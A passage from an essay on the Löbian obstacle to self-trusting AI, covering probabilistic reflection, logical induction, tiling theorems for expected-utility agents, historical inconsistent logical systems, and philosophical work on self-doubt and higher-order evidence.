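Nobody would choose that theory for a machine, but it means that both proposals depend on the soundness of T, which the agent cannot prove. The reply is that people have never had such a proof either. They rely on methods whose soundness they cannot establish from first principles. So do the designers of the original program, whose proofs guarantee results in the world only if its axioms are true. If T is sound, Payor's program is as safe as the first design, because whenever T proves that the successor is good, the successor is good.

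This reply rebuts the demand for a guarantee without assumptions, but it does not show that people's trust in their own methods is reliable enough to copy. Rogers would have the agent test its soundness by experience, as people do. Demski doubted that such tests could achieve much, because an agent's statements often concern things it cannot check, such as facts about the outside world or uncomputable facts about numbers. Testing also helps most when a mistake can be undone, and a parent that has handed control to a bad successor may not get it back.

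Weaver's and Payor's agents also act only on proofs, though of weaker statements, so they are not models of people. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) move further from the original program and study agents that use credences instead of proofs and choose whatever has the highest expected value. People's habits of judgement differ from both, and nobody has described them precisely enough to ask whether a person with those habits would approve a successor that shares them. Löb's theorem does not stop a program from having such habits and approving such a successor. But the program could approve that successor even if the habits were bad, so its approval would not be evidence that they are good.

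## The view that people trust by degrees

A mathematician can plan to rely on next year's theorems and be confident in each one, while still expecting an occasional mistake. Confidence comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and express as probabilities. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* started from a belief of this kind, "things I believe are probably true", so Löb's theorem may rule out only a certainty that people never had.

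Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Armstrong also found that it holds again if an agent knows its own credences exactly. Repeating Löb's proof with high credence in place of provability shows why.

### Where Löb's proof breaks

Suppose an agent uses a theory T to reason about its own credences, and T proves "if my credence in φ is at least 90 per cent, then φ". If Löb's theorem carried over to credences, T would also prove φ. As before, the argument uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves equivalent to "if my credence in L is at least 95 per cent, then φ". The agent can then reason as follows.

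1. Suppose my credence in L is at least 96 per cent.
2. Then I am at least 96 per cent sure that if my credence in L is at least 95 per cent, φ is true. That is what L amounts to.
3. I am also almost certain that my credence in L is at least 95 per cent.
4. So my credence in φ is at least 90 per cent.
5. So φ is true.

The agent has proved "if my credence in L is at least 96 per cent, then φ". To prove L, it needs the same statement with 95 instead of 96, and the argument does not cover credences between the two. Replacing 96 with 95.001 narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Line 3 assumes that the agent knows its credence only approximately, so it can be sure that a credence is above 95 per cent only if the credence exceeds 95 per cent by at least a small margin.

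If the agent knew its credences exactly, it could use 95 per cent throughout. It would then have proved L and so be certain of it, and φ would follow. The corresponding step in Löb's original proof is □φ → □□φ, which holds exactly because a theory either proves a sentence or doesn't.

If an agent knows its credences only approximately, the theorem itself can fail, not just this proof. Let φ be 0 = 1. T proves that 0 ≠ 1, so the agent can work out that its credence in 0 ≠ 1 is at least 99 per cent. If it also knows that its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it knows that its credence in 0 = 1 is at most 1 per cent. T therefore proves "if my credence in 0 = 1 is at least 90 per cent, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false, but T does not prove 0 = 1. PA cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" in this way, because it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

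This result does not let the agent accept the whole schema. Suppose the agent were certain, for every φ, that φ is true if its credence in φ is at least 90 per cent. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "my credence in G is below 90 per cent". If the agent's credence in G were at least 90 per cent, G would be true, so the credence would be below 90 per cent. The credence must therefore be below 90 per cent, which makes G true. But the agent has now proved G, so it is certain of G, which contradicts the conclusion that its credence in G is below 90 per cent. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) describes the version for complete certainty, known as the Kaplan-Montague paradox. That version arises from combining the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true with the rule that whatever one proves gets probability 1.

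People can reasonably reply that they never accepted such a schema. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of many things expects about a tenth of them to be false. But then their trust in their own beliefs must also be probabilistic, and an agent that trusts itself in this way has to reason about its own credences.

### What an agent can know about its own credences

Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that arguments like Löb's also apply to "simple-minded ways of doing probabilistic reasoning", and that she did not expect using probabilities to make the problem go away automatically. Exact self-knowledge is one example, and Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a consistent alternative to it in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013).

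They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that an expressive language cannot define which of its own sentences are true, because if it could, it could also express the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". They replaced truth with a probability function P that the language can talk about. In an extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they argue that people must treat most meaningful assertions probabilistically anyway, so little is lost if some sentences have probabilities between 0 and 1.

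They require P to be coherent. This means that one can assign weights, adding up to 1, to the possible interpretations of the language, so that the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the interpretations that make it true. The paper reduces this to three rules: tautologies have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Readers discussing *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* noticed that these rules do not seem to guarantee that equivalent sentences get the same probability, which coherence also requires. Adding a rule easily fixes this.

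No coherent P can satisfy the natural requirement for self-knowledge, which is that P(φ) lies between two fractions a and b exactly when P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1". If P(G) is below 1, the requirement makes P assign probability 1 to that statement, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below 1, so the requirement makes P(G) below 1, which is also a contradiction.

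Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The inner P is a symbol in the agent's language, and the outer P is the agent's actual probability function. The agent knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but perhaps not exactly.

Let G be equivalent to "the probability of G is below one half". If P(G) were above one half, the agent would know this and give G probability 0. If it were below one half, the agent would know that too and give G probability 1. So P(G) is exactly one half. The agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower range around one half, but it cannot be certain that P(G) is exactly one half, since it would then give G probability 0. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that P(G) is a tiny bit below one half.

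The paper's proof that such a P exists assigns to each coherent P the set of all coherent functions that describe P correctly to any finite precision. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, then shows that some P belongs to its own set and so describes itself in this way. The proof does not give a way to compute this P.

Löb showed that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem and apply it to "this sentence is probably true". But this sentence differs from Henkin's because the self-knowledge principle allows an agent either to be certain of it or to reject it, since certainty makes it true and rejection makes it false.

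Campbell-Moore proposes another repair in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, which gives some sentences only a range of probabilities. She also argues for stating the principle of self-knowledge with a truth predicate, and shows that this version is consistent in her system.

The 2013 result has limits that resemble the Löbian obstacle. P satisfies the self-knowledge principle, but assigning probability 1 to the general statement that it does would lead to a contradiction. The agent therefore cannot be certain of something true about itself, just as PA cannot prove its own soundness.

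*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* finds a stranger problem in the sentence G equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1". Under the weaker principle, P(G) must be 1, because the agent would be certain of G if P(G) were any lower. The agent is therefore certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. But because it is certain of G, it is also certain that P(G) is below 1. It believes that P(G) falls short of 1 by less than every fraction 1/n, which is impossible if the only whole numbers are the ordinary ones, so it gives probability 0 to the ordinary understanding of arithmetic. The agent badly fails Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement of coherent quantified belief, because it accepts every instance of "P(G) is above 1 − 1/n" but rejects the claim that this holds for all n.

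### Trusting tomorrow's credences

A coherent probability function P that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA also assigns probability 1 to every theorem of PA, including those nobody has proved. A reasoner with these probabilities can learn nothing from a new proof, so it has no use for trust in its future mathematical reasoning. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Logical Induction* (2016) with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as any mathematical truth does, so the laws of probability require one to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who has not calculated the digit should be only about 10 per cent sure that it is a 7.

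"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner whose credences change from day to day as a slow process of deduction proves new theorems. The credence in φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is also the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Traders buy and sell at these prices using strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the reasoner if its potential profits grow without limit while its potential losses stay bounded. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor, and the paper gives an algorithm for building one.

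Self-reference causes trouble here too, for example with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders can make a fortune by buying it when the price is below 50 cents and selling it otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring strategies to respond continuously to prices, so that a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. A trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders see prices only to a finite precision, much as the agent in the 2013 paper knows its own probabilities.

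The self-trust theorem concerns what the reasoner thinks on day n about its credence on some later day f(n). Choose a threshold p and a small margin δ. Let S be 0 if the later credence in φₙ is p or less, let it rise steadily as the credence rises above p, and let it stay at 1 once the credence reaches p + δ. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · S] ≳ p · Eₙ[S].

Here φₙ is a sentence that a program can write down quickly for each n, 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ is the expected value according to the credences on day n. The sign ≳ means that if the left side is smaller than the right, the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by Eₙ[S] shows that, roughly, the reasoner's present credence in φₙ, on the supposition that it will later be more than 70 per cent sure of φₙ, is already at least about 70 per cent. This resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, the rule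 that one's present credence in A, given that one's future credence in A will be r, should be r.

Roughly speaking, a reasoner without this trust would lose money. Suppose it kept selling shares in φₙ for 60 cents, with each sale cancelled unless the price was above 70 cents the next day. A trader could buy these shares, resell them the next day whenever the sale went through, and make at least 10 cents on each.

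S has to rise gradually because of sentences like the one about its own price. That sentence is false if its later price is above 50 cents, so a reasoner that supposed this would be certain that the sentence was false, instead of at least 50 per cent sure that it was true. But the later price is so close to 50 cents that S is almost 0, so this case has hardly any weight in the formula. With a threshold of 49 cents there is no problem, because the reasoner is about 50 per cent sure of the sentence, as the theorem requires.

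*Trusting Yourself (Formally)* left open whether an AI could consistently trust its future credences to within 0.01. In the long run, a logical inductor has a kind of trust very close to this, so approximate self-trust is possible for a computable reasoner that can refer to itself. This is the best evidence that Löb's theorem does not rule out people's belief that their own conclusions are "probably true".

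However, the theorem holds only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their bounds on how quickly the reasoner approaches it are poor. The reasoner might be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, though it would eventually correct this. We cannot be sure by any given date that its trust in itself has become reasonable. They also say that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and cannot decide what to think about, and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A mathematician, by contrast, has only limited time to think before deciding whether to rely on a lemma.

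The usefulness of this trust also depends on the theorems that the reasoner learns from. Suppose they come from the consistent theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA. The reasoner will become ever more certain of this falsehood, yet it will trust its future credences as much as any other logical inductor does. The theorem ensures that its present credences agree with the credences it expects to have later, which is useful only if those later credences are accurate.

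A logical inductor that learns from PA also never becomes certain that PA is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its credence in a sentence settles below 1 if the theory does not prove the sentence, and above 0 if the theory does not refute it. PA cannot prove its own consistency or, if it is sound, refute it, so the credence settles between 0 and 1. This is more support for PA's consistency than PA itself provides, and it may resemble the attitude of a careful mathematician, who would also not be completely certain. But the result allows a credence of 1 per cent as well as one of 99 per cent, and most mathematicians would think 1 per cent absurd.

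### From credences to successors

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make choices, so it can't approve a successor by itself. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self given the opportunity. The parent in the tiling paper needs a proof that its successor will achieve the goal, but an agent that maximizes expected utility only has to find that no available modification would be better.

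Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every observation it might make. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that the agent's utility depends only on how it behaves and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Self-modification then brings no advantage, since the agent can include the same behaviour in its original policy. But this agent never has to trust a later self, because it has made all its decisions in advance.

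In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately, when it needs to, and may not know what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose the agent has to press either a red or a green button, then do so again after forgetting its first choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, even though two green presses would pay more. It would then have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that the individual actions of a good policy always look good to the agent, but they call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent's trust then comes from the assumption and not from an understanding of how it makes decisions.

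Their main theorem uses five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes only one other choice and does not force any further modifications.
- Forcing a later choice is exactly as good as behaving the same way now and then making that later choice freely.
- The agent is certain that it will always choose the action with the highest expected utility, though it may not know which action that is.
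- It is certain that the best later action, considered alone, also belongs to the best combination of present and later actions.
- It expects that leaving the later choice to its own decision procedure will be at least as good as fixing the best combination now.

The agent gains nothing by forcing a particular later choice instead of making the same choice freely. That choice is no better than the best one available, and the agent expects its decision procedure to do at least as well as the best. It knows that it will use this procedure, so it has no reason to interfere. Demski and colleagues consider this a real advance on their simpler results, because the agent reasons about its later decisions from general knowledge of how it makes them, as Vingean reflection requires. However, the theorem does not show that the agent will leave itself unmodified, since it might be indifferent between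 modifying itself and not doing so.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Suppose the agent estimates that the best action available tomorrow has an expected utility of 60. The assumption requires it to expect at least 60 from "whatever I then calculate to be best", even if it does not yet know which action this is. An agent that suspected a mistake in its calculations might expect only 55, and it would do better to choose tomorrow's action today. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

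Much like the soundness schema for the parent program, the assumption lets the agent go from "my later self will judge this action best" to "this action will be as good as the best". For a proof-based agent, Löb's theorem makes the corresponding step inconsistent. Nobody has shown that the step is inconsistent for an agent with credences, but the theorem about such agents assumes it without explaining what would justify it. That theorem makes it more plausible that an agent could have the trust people seem to have, but the argument from human reasoners requires this trust to be reasonable, which the theorem cannot show. It also leaves open whether trust by degrees could be strong enough for a billion rewritings.

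The theorem also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 probability function could handle these without contradiction, but it is not computationally feasible. A logical inductor is computable, but its early credences can be almost anything. This is a serious problem for an updateless agent, which bases its decisions on the credences it started with. A logical inductor also has credences in only finitely many sentences each day. A full description of its credences is much longer than any of these sentences, so it cannot yet consider what it would do in each possible state of belief.

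Demski and colleagues describe unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat that addresses the problem of length by adding rules for credences in very long sentences. They conjecture that a few more such rules would be enough for a tiling theorem about agents with limited computing power, though they expect that theorem to be "still woefully unrealistic".

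## The view that human reasoning may be unsound

The argument from human reasoners works only if people's trust in themselves is reasonable. It may not be, because people may be unsound, meaning that their methods of reasoning sometimes lead them to false conclusions. Among theories that contain PA, only the inconsistent ones prove their own soundness schema, and such a proof is no reason to believe the theory. If people trust themselves for a similar reason, an engineer can't learn from them how a sound reasoner could trust itself.

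Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, holds that Gödel's limitation applies to actual human thought only if people are infallible, an assumption he considers "extremely brittle". But a reasoner that escapes the limitation by being inconsistent is not a useful model for a self-trusting agent. A commenter on the post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* thought that Löbian obstacles amount to "you can't be sure that you are not insane". A proof of one's own sanity would not remove that worry, because an insane reasoner could have such a proof too.

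The objection is serious even if people are right about most things, because careful people can be confident in an inconsistent system without noticing the inconsistency. This has happened several times in the history of logic.

### Inconsistent systems that experts trusted

Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic in his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*. His fifth law implied that every concept has an extension, the collection of things that fall under it. In 1893 he wrote that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over this law. In June 1902, when the second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Frege added an appendix with a weaker law, but Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that this law also leads to a contradiction if there are at least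 two objects. Frege eventually gave up basing arithmetic on logic and, near the end of his life, tried to base it on geometry.

Alonzo Church published a new system of logic in 1932, hoping to avoid such paradoxes. In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, Kleene (1981) recalls taking Church's course at Princeton in autumn 1931, when John von Neumann came to lecture on Gödel's theorems. Church immediately thought that his own system might be different enough for the second theorem not to apply. "Indeed, Church was right!" Kleene writes, because the system is inconsistent and therefore does prove its own consistency.

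Church had admitted in print that this was possible. Kleene nevertheless spent his doctoral years developing the theory of whole numbers inside the system, and the university accepted his thesis in September 1933. That autumn he and J. Barkley Rosser began to suspect a contradiction. They proved it the following spring and published the proof in 1935. Haskell Curry later found a much simpler contradiction in systems of this kind, using the paradox that resembles the proof of Löb's theorem.

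Kleene rewrote his thesis, keeping only the work in the full system needed to prove that system inconsistent and moving the rest to a theory of functions that did not depend on the system's logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*, Church likewise isolated the part of his system that dealt only with functions and proved it consistent in 1935. In 1936 he published an improved version, the untyped lambda calculus, in the paper where he also showed that no mechanical method can determine whether any given formula is provable.

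W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) blocked Russell's paradox by allowing only some classes to be members of other classes. In 1942 Rosser derived a different paradox from the book's system. It concerns the ordinals, the numbers that measure the length of an ordered series. The ordinals themselves form such a series, so its length would be an ordinal greater than every ordinal. Quine first made a temporary fix of his own, then adopted a repair by Hao Wang for the revised edition of 1951. Wang had shown that the repaired system is consistent if an older system of Quine's is. In 2024 Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw completed a computer-checked proof that the older system is consistent.

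Per Martin-Löf's 1971 theory of types contained a type of all types, including itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed that a variant of the ordinal paradox arises in the theory, so it proves every statement. Martin-Löf's preprint had included a proof that every calculation in the theory ends, which would have implied that the theory was consistent. But his informal argument relied on assumptions like the ones that made the theory inconsistent. This is about as close as a person has come to what an inconsistent theory does when it proves its own soundness. He never published the preprint. In 1972 he replaced the theory with one that has no type of all types, and he later added an infinite series of "universes", each a member of the next.

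An inconsistency can also remain hidden until someone extends a system. Ahrenbach finds that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics of knowledge and belief that become inconsistent once the agents can form sentences about their own knowledge. Each principle of these logics looks harmless alone, so he has to weaken the logics to avoid the inconsistency.

These cases are good evidence that an expert's confidence in a new foundation is a poor guide to its consistency. They are weaker evidence against established mathematics. Logicians found the contradictions in the systems of Frege, Church, Quine and Martin-Löf within nine years of publication, but nobody has found one in PA or ZF after about a century of use. That record does not prove PA or ZF consistent, since either could contain a contradiction that nobody has discovered.

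### An author who expects mistakes

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has carefully checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that some mistakes surely remain. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the author's beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is false. The author is therefore certain to be unsound, but still seems more reasonable than a colleague who denies having made any mistakes.

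Credences remove the appearance of contradiction. Suppose the book contains 100 independent claims and the author is 99 per cent sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The author should be 63 per cent sure that the book contains a mistake. With 500 such claims the figure rises to more than 99 per cent, so the author should be surer of the preface than of any single claim in the book. These probabilities are consistent. A contradiction arises only if the author turns each high credence into a plain belief and then combines the beliefs, as a formal theory does. A theory that proves each of the 100 claims also proves that they are all true, so if it proves the preface as well, it is inconsistent and proves every statement.

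The calculation assumes that the author's mistakes are independent, as slips in arithmetic might be. Frege's mistake was different because many of his theorems depended on a single law. If 100 claims all depend on an axiom that is 99 per cent likely to be true, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance that they are all true is 99 per cent instead of 37. But if the axiom is false, all 100 proofs fail. So an author who has made few mistakes so far may still be at risk of a very large one.

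The author in Makinson's example believes that each of their conclusions is probably true, which is the kind of trust that *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* attributed to people. This trust is reasonable even though the author is unsound. The objection that human reasoning may be unsound therefore defeats the argument from human reasoners only if that argument requires people to trust all their conclusions at once, as the parent program must when it approves an offspring.

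### Hume's doubts about doubts

Even trust in a single conclusion may be hard to justify. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that no mathematician is expert enough to be fully confident in a result as soon as he discovers it. His confidence grows each time he checks the proof, grows further when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. Hume inferred that even mathematical knowledge is only probable, because people can make mistakes in applying rules that are themselves certain.

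He then applied this reasoning to the estimate of probability itself. Someone who thinks she is 99 per cent likely to be right has judged her own reliability, and that judgement could be mistaken. Allowing for this requires a further judgement, which could also be mistaken, and so on without end. Hume thought that each new doubt would weaken the original belief until nothing was left of it.

The conclusion does not follow. If each round of doubt multiplied her confidence by 0.99, it would fall below one half after 69 rounds and approach zero. But if each doubt were half as large as the one before, with factors of 0.99, 0.995, 0.9975 and so on, her confidence would stay above 98 per cent forever. Doubt about an estimate need not lower it at all, since the estimate may as easily be too low as too high. Someone who thinks her chance of being right is equally likely to be 80 or 100 per cent should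 still be 90 per cent confident.

In practice people do stop, but it is hard to find a reason for stopping at one point and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a witness who saw a murder at close range and is confident that she has picked out the murderer. She then learns that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, especially under stress. Suppose that witnesses who are 95 per cent sure are right 70 per cent of the time. She might lower her confidence to 70 per cent, and lower it again only if she had evidence about how well witnesses do after making this correction. Roush's *Second guessing* (2009) develops a general framework for such corrections, which she says provides a principled way of knowing when to stop.

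Hume did not think anyone could live by his argument. He wrote that nature makes us form judgements just as it makes us breathe, and that reasoning as strained as his regress has little effect on what we believe. This explains why people keep trusting themselves, but it doesn't show that they are right to. A programmer could give a machine the same inability to doubt itself, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

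### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Hume's doubts apply to everyone at all times. Philosophers now pay more attention to specific reasons for doubting a particular piece of reasoning, which they call higher-order evidence. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a doctor who prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep bears on whether he read the symptoms correctly, though not on the patient's illness itself, so he should become less confident and check his reasoning again.

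In another of Christensen's examples, someone takes part in an experiment with a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. It affects 80 per cent of people, who almost always give wrong answers but feel normal. In a practice question, the subject is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he confidently concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then he learns that the coffee he has just drunk contained the drug. His answer is correct and his proof is complete, but he should now think he has only about a 20 per cent chance of being right. A friend who knows about the coffee but has not drunk any can remain certain of the same answer.

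Christensen argues that even a thinker who never makes mistakes should respond in this way, because she could receive strong but misleading evidence that someone had drugged her. So even a sound reasoner should not ignore signs that it is unsound. The program in the tiling paper cannot respond to such signs, because adding axioms to a formal theory never removes a theorem. An agent with coherent credences has the same problem, because no evidence about coffee can lower the probability of 1 that it assigns to the solution.

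Not everyone agrees that higher-order evidence should change beliefs about the original subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out an objection by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio using the case of Aisha, a pilot who correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Aisha then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. In a version where her instruments settle the matter, the objection goes as follows.

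1. Aisha's evidence entails that she has enough fuel.
2. It still entails this after she learns about the hypoxia, because she has not lost any evidence.
3. Rationality requires her to believe what her evidence entails.
4. So it requires her to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. If higher-order evidence matters in the way Christensen thinks, rationality also requires her to suspend judgement about the fuel.
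6. So rationality requires her to break one of its own rules.

Lasonen-Aarnio finds a similar conflict in a case where the evidence supports a belief without entailing it. A similar problem therefore remains even if one rejects the third line on the grounds that nobody can believe everything that follows from their evidence. Adding exceptions to the rules does not help either, because a reasoner could get evidence that she had misapplied the amended rules. The same doubt can arise about a higher rule for choosing which rule to follow. A single rule giving the right response to every possible situation would be too complex for anyone to grasp, and it would have to be immune to doubt. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if some rule can be immune, the ordinary rules about fuel should not be immune too.

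She concludes that Aisha should remain confident about the fuel while believing that her evidence probably does not support this confidence. Sophie Horowitz replies that, on this view, if Aisha made many such calculations at high altitude and remained confident in every answer, she could count them all as successes and infer from this perfect record that the altitude had never affected her. This inference would be absurd for much the same reason as accepting an inconsistent theory's proof of its own soundness. Horowitz's reply makes it hard to accept that Aisha should ignore the hypoxia when she thinks about the fuel, though it does not provide the rule that Lasonen-Aarnio asks for.

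Any such rule might also apply to itself. Suppose Sam believes that evidence of one's own mistakes should weaken one's beliefs, and then finds that equally thoughtful people reject this principle. The principle seems to require him to doubt it, but if he stops following it, he loses his reason for the doubt. Adam Elga would exempt the principle from doubt, because he thinks our most basic methods of forming beliefs must recommend themselves. Christensen thinks Sam should keep following the principle even while he doubts it. A machine could do this if its program applied the principle no matter how confident the machine was in it.

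### How unreliable a person can believe herself to be

Doubt about one's own reasoning seems to have a limit. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish between learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it tracks the truth poorly, and learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to get things wrong. We can ignore an adviser who answers at random, and if an adviser is always wrong about yes-or-no questions, we can learn a lot by believing the opposite of what they say. But people who discover that they themselves are always wrong cannot accept this and keep their beliefs unchanged.

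*Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007) recounts an example from Egan and Elga in which Professor X reads Professor Z's track record and concludes that Z's views on geology are highly inaccurate. This conclusion is unremarkable until X discovers that she is Z. The record is now evidence that her own present views are mistaken, so she should change them. Once she does, the poor record no longer describes what she believes.

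Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken one can reasonably consider oneself about a subject. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a geologist has 100 beliefs about geology, knows what they are, and is at least 90 per cent sure of each. She must then expect no more than 10 of them to be false. If she gave probability c to the claim that at least 50 were false, she would have to expect at least 50c false beliefs, so c can be no more than 20 per cent. The calculation uses no information about rocks or her skill as a geologist. So a person who thinks most of her beliefs are true has not thereby shown any skill, since anyone with confident and coherent beliefs must think the same.

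Real people do not always know what they believe, which leaves more room for self-distrust. Christensen imagines psychologists telling him that he probably has a credence of about one in 10,000 that he is the Messiah, as many people brought up in his culture do. Millions of people share this credence, so even if he does have it, he should think the chance that he is the Messiah is below one in a million. He therefore considers his own credence about a hundred times too high. He would not disagree with his own credence in this way if he were certain of his exact credences, but Christensen argues that even a perfectly rational agent would lack this certainty, because it could not rule out mistakes about its own mind. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, goes further, describing cases in which actual people become more rational by considering themselves anti-experts.

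### Keeping errors local

The most promising reply to the objection is that people can be unsound and still reliable, because their errors usually remain local and somebody eventually repairs them. Kleene's thesis is a good example. He worked in an inconsistent system in which 1 = 2 was provable, but he never believed that 1 = 2, and he did not use the contradiction to prove anything else. In the manuscript he submitted for publication in October 1933, before the contradiction was established, he noted that all his formal definitions used only the part of the system that dealt with functions. Most of his work survived after the system was found to be inconsistent.

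Much of Frege's work survived too. He needed his fifth law mainly to show that two concepts have the same number of instances exactly when the instances can be paired off one to one. In the 1980s, logicians confirmed that the basic laws of arithmetic follow from this principle without the fifth law. They also confirmed that the principle is consistent if a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is consistent. Frege's confidence in his conclusions about arithmetic was therefore much better founded than his confidence in the system he used to prove them.

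Only measurement can show how often such errors occur in ordinary published proofs and how many go unnoticed. But these examples suggest why an inconsistency did so little damage. Kleene and Frege knew a great deal about numbers independently of their systems, and they were looking for proofs of things they had other reasons to believe. A program with an inconsistent theory and no other source of knowledge would have no reason to reject any proof it found.

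To contain errors as people do, a formal agent would first need to keep a contradiction from implying every sentence. Paraconsistent logics do this. They would help a machine with a mistaken axiom, but they do not by themselves remove the Löbian obstacle, because the nine-line proof of Löb's theorem never uses the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. A paraconsistent agent that accepted its whole soundness schema would therefore still prove every sentence, unless its logic also gave up one of the more basic steps in that proof.

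The agent would also need a record of which conclusions depend on which assumptions, so that when an assumption failed it could withdraw the conclusions that relied on it. It would also have to choose which assumption to withdraw. In the 1980s Makinson, Carlos Alchourrón and Peter Gärdenfors developed a theory of how to give up a belief while keeping as many others as possible. There are usually several ways to do this, and logic alone does not determine which is best. Frege suspected his fifth law before Russell's letter arrived because it seemed less obvious to him than his other laws, and a machine would need some similar ranking of its assumptions.

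Looking for contradictions would not uncover every error. The theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA is consistent, so an agent that used it could search forever without finding a contradiction. To discover the error, it would need to compare its conclusions with something outside the theory, as a forecaster compares predictions with the weather. But an agent with coherent credences may be unable to learn from this comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cites a result by Philip Dawid (1982) that a coherent forecaster must not revise its probabilities in response to a finite track record, however strongly the record suggests that they are badly calibrated. Roush's framework avoids this by giving the agent separate probabilities for how reliable its own judgements are.

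The parent program would then no longer have to believe that every conclusion of its offspring is true. It could approve the offspring if it expected the offspring to catch most of its errors before they did serious harm. This expectation is weaker than the soundness schema, and the parent could support it with evidence from earlier programs. However, the parent would have to trust the offspring's method of finding and repairing errors, which the offspring might rewrite. Weaver mentions the possibility of restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. If the repair method were protected, later versions could not damage it or correct faults in it.

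## Can a reasoner extend trust to its own theory step by step?

A mathematician who thinks PA is sound can add its soundness schema to her axioms, then do the same for the resulting theory. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the theory she uses after each step is stronger than the one whose soundness it asserts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's successors use weaker and weaker theories from such a hierarchy until none are left, whereas the mathematician can always move to a stronger one. It is less clear whether this could ever amount to trusting herself.

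### What one step proves

PA₁ is PA with its soundness schema added, PA₂ is PA₁ with the schema for PA₁ added, and so on. PA₁ proves that PA is consistent. It also proves Goodstein's theorem, that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and reaches zero only after a number of steps that has more than 120 million digits. PA does not prove the theorem, but it does prove each case separately. It also proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches zero". PA₁ lets the mathematician delete the words "PA proves" from that statement, which leaves Goodstein's theorem.

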